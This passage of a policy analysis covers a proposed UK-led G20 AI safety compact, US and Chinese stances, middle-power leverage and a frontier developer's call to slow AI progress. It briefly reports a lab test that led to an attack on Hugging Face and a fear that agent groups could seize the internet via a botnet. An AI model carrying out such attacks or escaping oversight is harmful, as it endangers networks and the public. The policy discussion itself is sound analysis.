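The second and third principles are the most useful for safety, but Burnham has not yet said what counts as an incident, who counts as independent or what happens to a developer that fails an assessment. Tim Clement-Jones, who chairs a parliamentary group on AI, said the principles needed a lot of work, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of a Politico report.

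Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi already raised the idea at the G20 summit in South Africa in November 2025, where he called for a global compact on AI with human oversight, transparency and strict limits on criminal uses (Outlook India's *Modi Calls For Global AI Compact And Human-Centred Tech At G20*). Bhaumik notes in *PM Modi goes against Donald Trump's stand, seeks global governance for AI* that Washington strongly opposed international oversight. The United States also boycotted the summit.

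#### The timetable

- December 2026: Britain's AISI is expected to publish draft technical standards before G20 leaders meet near Miami. The summit has no separate session on AI planned, so British officials intend to raise the four principles in private.
- December 2026 to March 2027: The leaders' negotiators hold their first meetings, which usually settle the outline of what a summit will try to agree.
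- 27–28 November 2027: Leaders meet in Manchester, where Burnham hopes they will agree to the compact.

The Miami summit had not taken place by 4 December. Burnham told MPs that waiting until November 2027 would be too late. In a letter he received, quoted in Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, seeks G20 accord*, AISI said that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, though it was highly uncertain about this.

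Some British officials would begin with standards that companies can largely supervise themselves and leave a formal agreement on regulation until later, according to enikos.gr. This would give Britain something to show in 2027. But Andrew Strait, who led AISI's work on societal resilience until August, thinks full standards would take years to develop.

#### The American and Chinese positions

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Burnham has assured Washington that Britain will take a measured approach. President Trump has acknowledged some risks from AI but called warnings of an existential threat a "HOAX". People familiar with the British plan expect the United States, China or both to resist any formal agreement.

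The two powers have already backed a G20 text that takes a different approach. A few weeks before Xi's visit to Washington in September, ministers from every member, including China, endorsed the American "Carolina Principles". Under these non-binding guidelines, governments should regulate AI sector by sector, avoid creating new regulators and consider the cost of delaying new products, according to Eastland's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. Trump wants G20 leaders to adopt them formally in Miami, just before Burnham takes over.

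The Carolina Principles do not rule out the Manchester Compact, since an existing body like AISI could carry out independent assessments. They also do little to constrain the countries that endorsed them. Australia, a G20 member, announced plans for a new regulator in November. Burnham can take comfort from this if Washington cites the principles against him, but countries might ignore his own compact just as easily.

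China's endorsement did not mean it agreed with Washington about safety. That same week, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV accused the United States of using safety boundaries to control the technology and criticised Anthropic for denying China its most powerful models. Beijing would probably be more interested in an agreement that gave it access to American models than in one about the dangers of open-weight models.

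The G20's record gives limited grounds for hope. Turobov (2025), in *The G20’s Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, analysed 71 official documents from 2016 to 2024 and found that they never describe AI governance in terms of competition, race or rivalry. He sees this as evidence that the group has protected cooperation on AI from other disputes. It could also mean that members leave out whatever they disagree about. The G20's AI principles of 2019 were non-binding, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *The G20 AI Prosperity Objectives* (2026) likewise encourages members to share information voluntarily, for instance on training workers.

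### What can middle powers use?

Britain cannot compete with the United States or China in computing power or number of developers (The National, *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology*, 2026). It is a middle power, a state with some influence on AI policy but without the resources of the two leaders. Such states have four main sources of leverage.

A coalition of countries could set conditions for selling AI, as the EU already does and Australia plans to. Acting together would strengthen these rules, because a developer can leave one small market more easily than a dozen. But access to American AI also matters to these countries. Washington cut foreigners off from Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, which Manthorpe writes in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* caused "a major panic" among AI thinkers outside the United States. A government whose banks and hospitals rely on an American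 model will hesitate to exclude it.

AISI can offer developers the testing skill they want to help them find flaws before criminals do. Smout and Piper report that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has called for more international cooperation in testing new models. A coalition would need the developer's consent to test closed models, but without it could still examine every leading Chinese open-weight release and warn buyers about the dangerous ones.

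**Chip supply.** The Dutch company ASML makes machines that factories like Taiwan's TSMC need to produce the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory. In theory, these suppliers' governments could require buyers to accept safety tests. This may be their strongest source of leverage, because no frontier developer can do without the hardware. But it would work slowly, since developers already own millions of chips, and it would harm the governments that used it. A proposed American measure to restrict China's access to chips has met opposition in the Netherlands, which suggests that the Dutch would be reluctant to limit sales for safety. Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence, so they may also be reluctant to impose tests that it opposes.

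On 4 December King Charles III received executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon at Buckingham Palace to launch the Dumfries House Principles for AI. Under one principle, developers and the businesses that deploy their models share responsibility for foreseeable harm. The principles are not meant to shape future regulation. Britain can bring important people together, but a Labour MP complained to Politico that neither Beijing nor Washington knows what it wants from the G20.

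A smaller group could help Britain prepare its case. Rogers (2026) proposes in *Britain’s chairing of the G20 should start with the Commonwealth* that Britain, Australia, Canada, Ghana, India, Singapore and South Africa agree on positions before G20 meetings. He has minerals, climate and debt in mind, but the idea might also suit AI, because Britain, Australia, Canada and Singapore already belong to the international network of testing institutes.

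Even together, middle powers could not bind the American or Chinese armed forces, a state project that sells nothing abroad, or a developer that does not want their business. Chinese companies that publish their models for free may be among those developers.

### The developers' calls to slow down

Companies could also act before governments do. In September, Anthropic's head argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can catch up. The essay links this goal to *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter published in July. Amodei doesn't want to stop training or technical progress.

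His first reason is that AI has been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. His second is the attack on Hugging Face, which convinced him that a more capable group of agents could do catastrophic damage. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, but he does not support this with a calculation.

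The September essay proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. They check how it trains its models as well as the finished products, and report incidents. Banks sometimes work with embedded supervisors in a similar way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult, so they would need help from governments.
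3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step and has begun working with embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would do little to prevent accidents inside laboratories, such as the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

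By November Amodei was asking governments for a law as well as help. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines one that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, and pace frontier development more generally.

He supports coordination with China on safety and praises the planned incident channel, but he would keep export controls. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants stronger protection against model theft and measures against unauthorised distillation, and insists that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. He rejects a complete halt partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

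Neither government welcomed the September essay. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump said no to a slowdown, and that Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and exclude it from global governance. Amodei's support for export controls made that accusation predictable.

Critics in the United States question Amodei's motives as well as his plan. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but asks whether the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown could help the leading company stay ahead. But independent evaluators and a binding law would restrict Anthropic too, and the case for them does not depend on Amodei's motives.

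### Who benefits without paying?

Sheehan responds to the free-riding concern by arguing that each country would take the precautions anyway for its own security. This is true of some precautions but not others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety measure costs a country 15 and prevents expected harm worth 12 at home and 18 abroad. The country will not adopt it alone. If its rival can adopt a similar measure, a deal would leave each country 15 better off, because each would pay 15 and avoid harm worth 30. Without a deal, each would rather pay nothing and benefit from the other's measure.

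Exchanging information can solve part of this problem by making the measure cheaper. If a shared test method reduced the cost from 15 to 10, each country would adopt the measure because it saves 12 at home. Safety in parallel could therefore achieve the most with cheap precautions that mostly protect the country taking them, such as better test environments. It helps much less with expensive ones, such as delaying a profitable model.

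Some free riding is harmless to the British plan. AISI loses nothing if a country reads its test results without contributing. But free riding could undermine strict rules, because a country outside the compact could attract developers by offering weaker ones.

Free riding is most serious for the developers' proposal, because a company that slows down may lose customers and investment to one that does not. The second step of Amodei's plan is meant to prevent this among companies in democratic countries, but it does not cover China. Suppose that American models are six months ahead, and American developers slow to half speed while Chinese developers continue at their present rate. The Chinese developers would catch up after 12 months. The Americans would have made six months' worth of progress in that time, so they would have gained six extra months for safety work. At three-quarters speed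 they would keep the lead for 24 months but still gain only six extra months, because the extra time cannot exceed the lead, however gently they slow down.

Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. The United States could gain that much time without losing its lead only if Chinese developers slowed down as well. Export controls might slow them, and if Chinese companies rely heavily on distilling American models, slower American progress would also hold them back. But the public evidence of distillation is thin, and Chinese models have stayed close to American ones despite years of controls. Without Beijing's cooperation, an American slowdown could probably gain some months but is unlikely to gain years.

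### If one power stays out

Safety work that each country does in parallel suffers least if the other withdraws. If China ended its exchanges with the United States, American tests and safeguards would still make American models safer, but they would not protect Americans from a Chinese model. Washington would also know less about what Chinese developers were doing.

The Manchester Compact would lose more, and what it lost would depend on which country was missing. Without the United States, no member government would have direct authority over most of the leading developers, including over their internal experiments. Britain could still make agreements with the companies, as AISI already does, but Washington might forbid them to share a model with foreigners, as its June order did. Without China, the compact would not cover most of the leading open-weight models, although these lag behind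 American models, which would give its members some warning.

Britain could go ahead with a "coalition of the willing", which British officials have spoken of. Such a coalition would be enough to set common test methods and share incident reports. But if it included the United States and excluded China, China might see this as another attempt at containment. Inviting Chinese experts to comment on the technical standards would take little effort and would make it easier for China to sign later.

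### Will anyone enforce it?

Sheehan's proposal includes no international commitments, so enforcement depends entirely on national law, which is weak in the United States. A Chinese delegation could explain a compulsory testing system, but the Americans could describe only a federal process that developers are free to ignore. The exchange might persuade American officials to strengthen the law, but it would not oblige them to.

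The Manchester Compact is more likely to repeat the Seoul commitments, in which companies wrote their own thresholds and judged their own compliance. Burnham replies that countries would put the principles into practice at home, as they did with financial reforms after 2008. But when the G20 agreed on those reforms, most large economies already had regulators with legal power over banks. Many, including Britain, have no similar regulator for frontier AI. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that the British government plans cybersecurity reviews and legislation. A British law requiring developers to report incidents and accept independent tests would make the compact more credible than another round of signatures would, and Parliament could pass it without waiting for Manchester.

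Compliance with the developers' proposal would be easier to check than compliance with most earlier pledges, because embedded evaluators would let outsiders see what happens inside the company. Before a model did any harm, they might notice that staff had skipped a test or ignored a warning. Their independence would depend on who chooses them, who pays them and what they may publish. Under a voluntary arrangement, a company could end their access if they found something embarrassing. A law could forbid this and require the evaluators to report to a regulator as well as to the company. The regulator could then check the developer's disclosures against the evaluators' reports and pass warnings to other governments.
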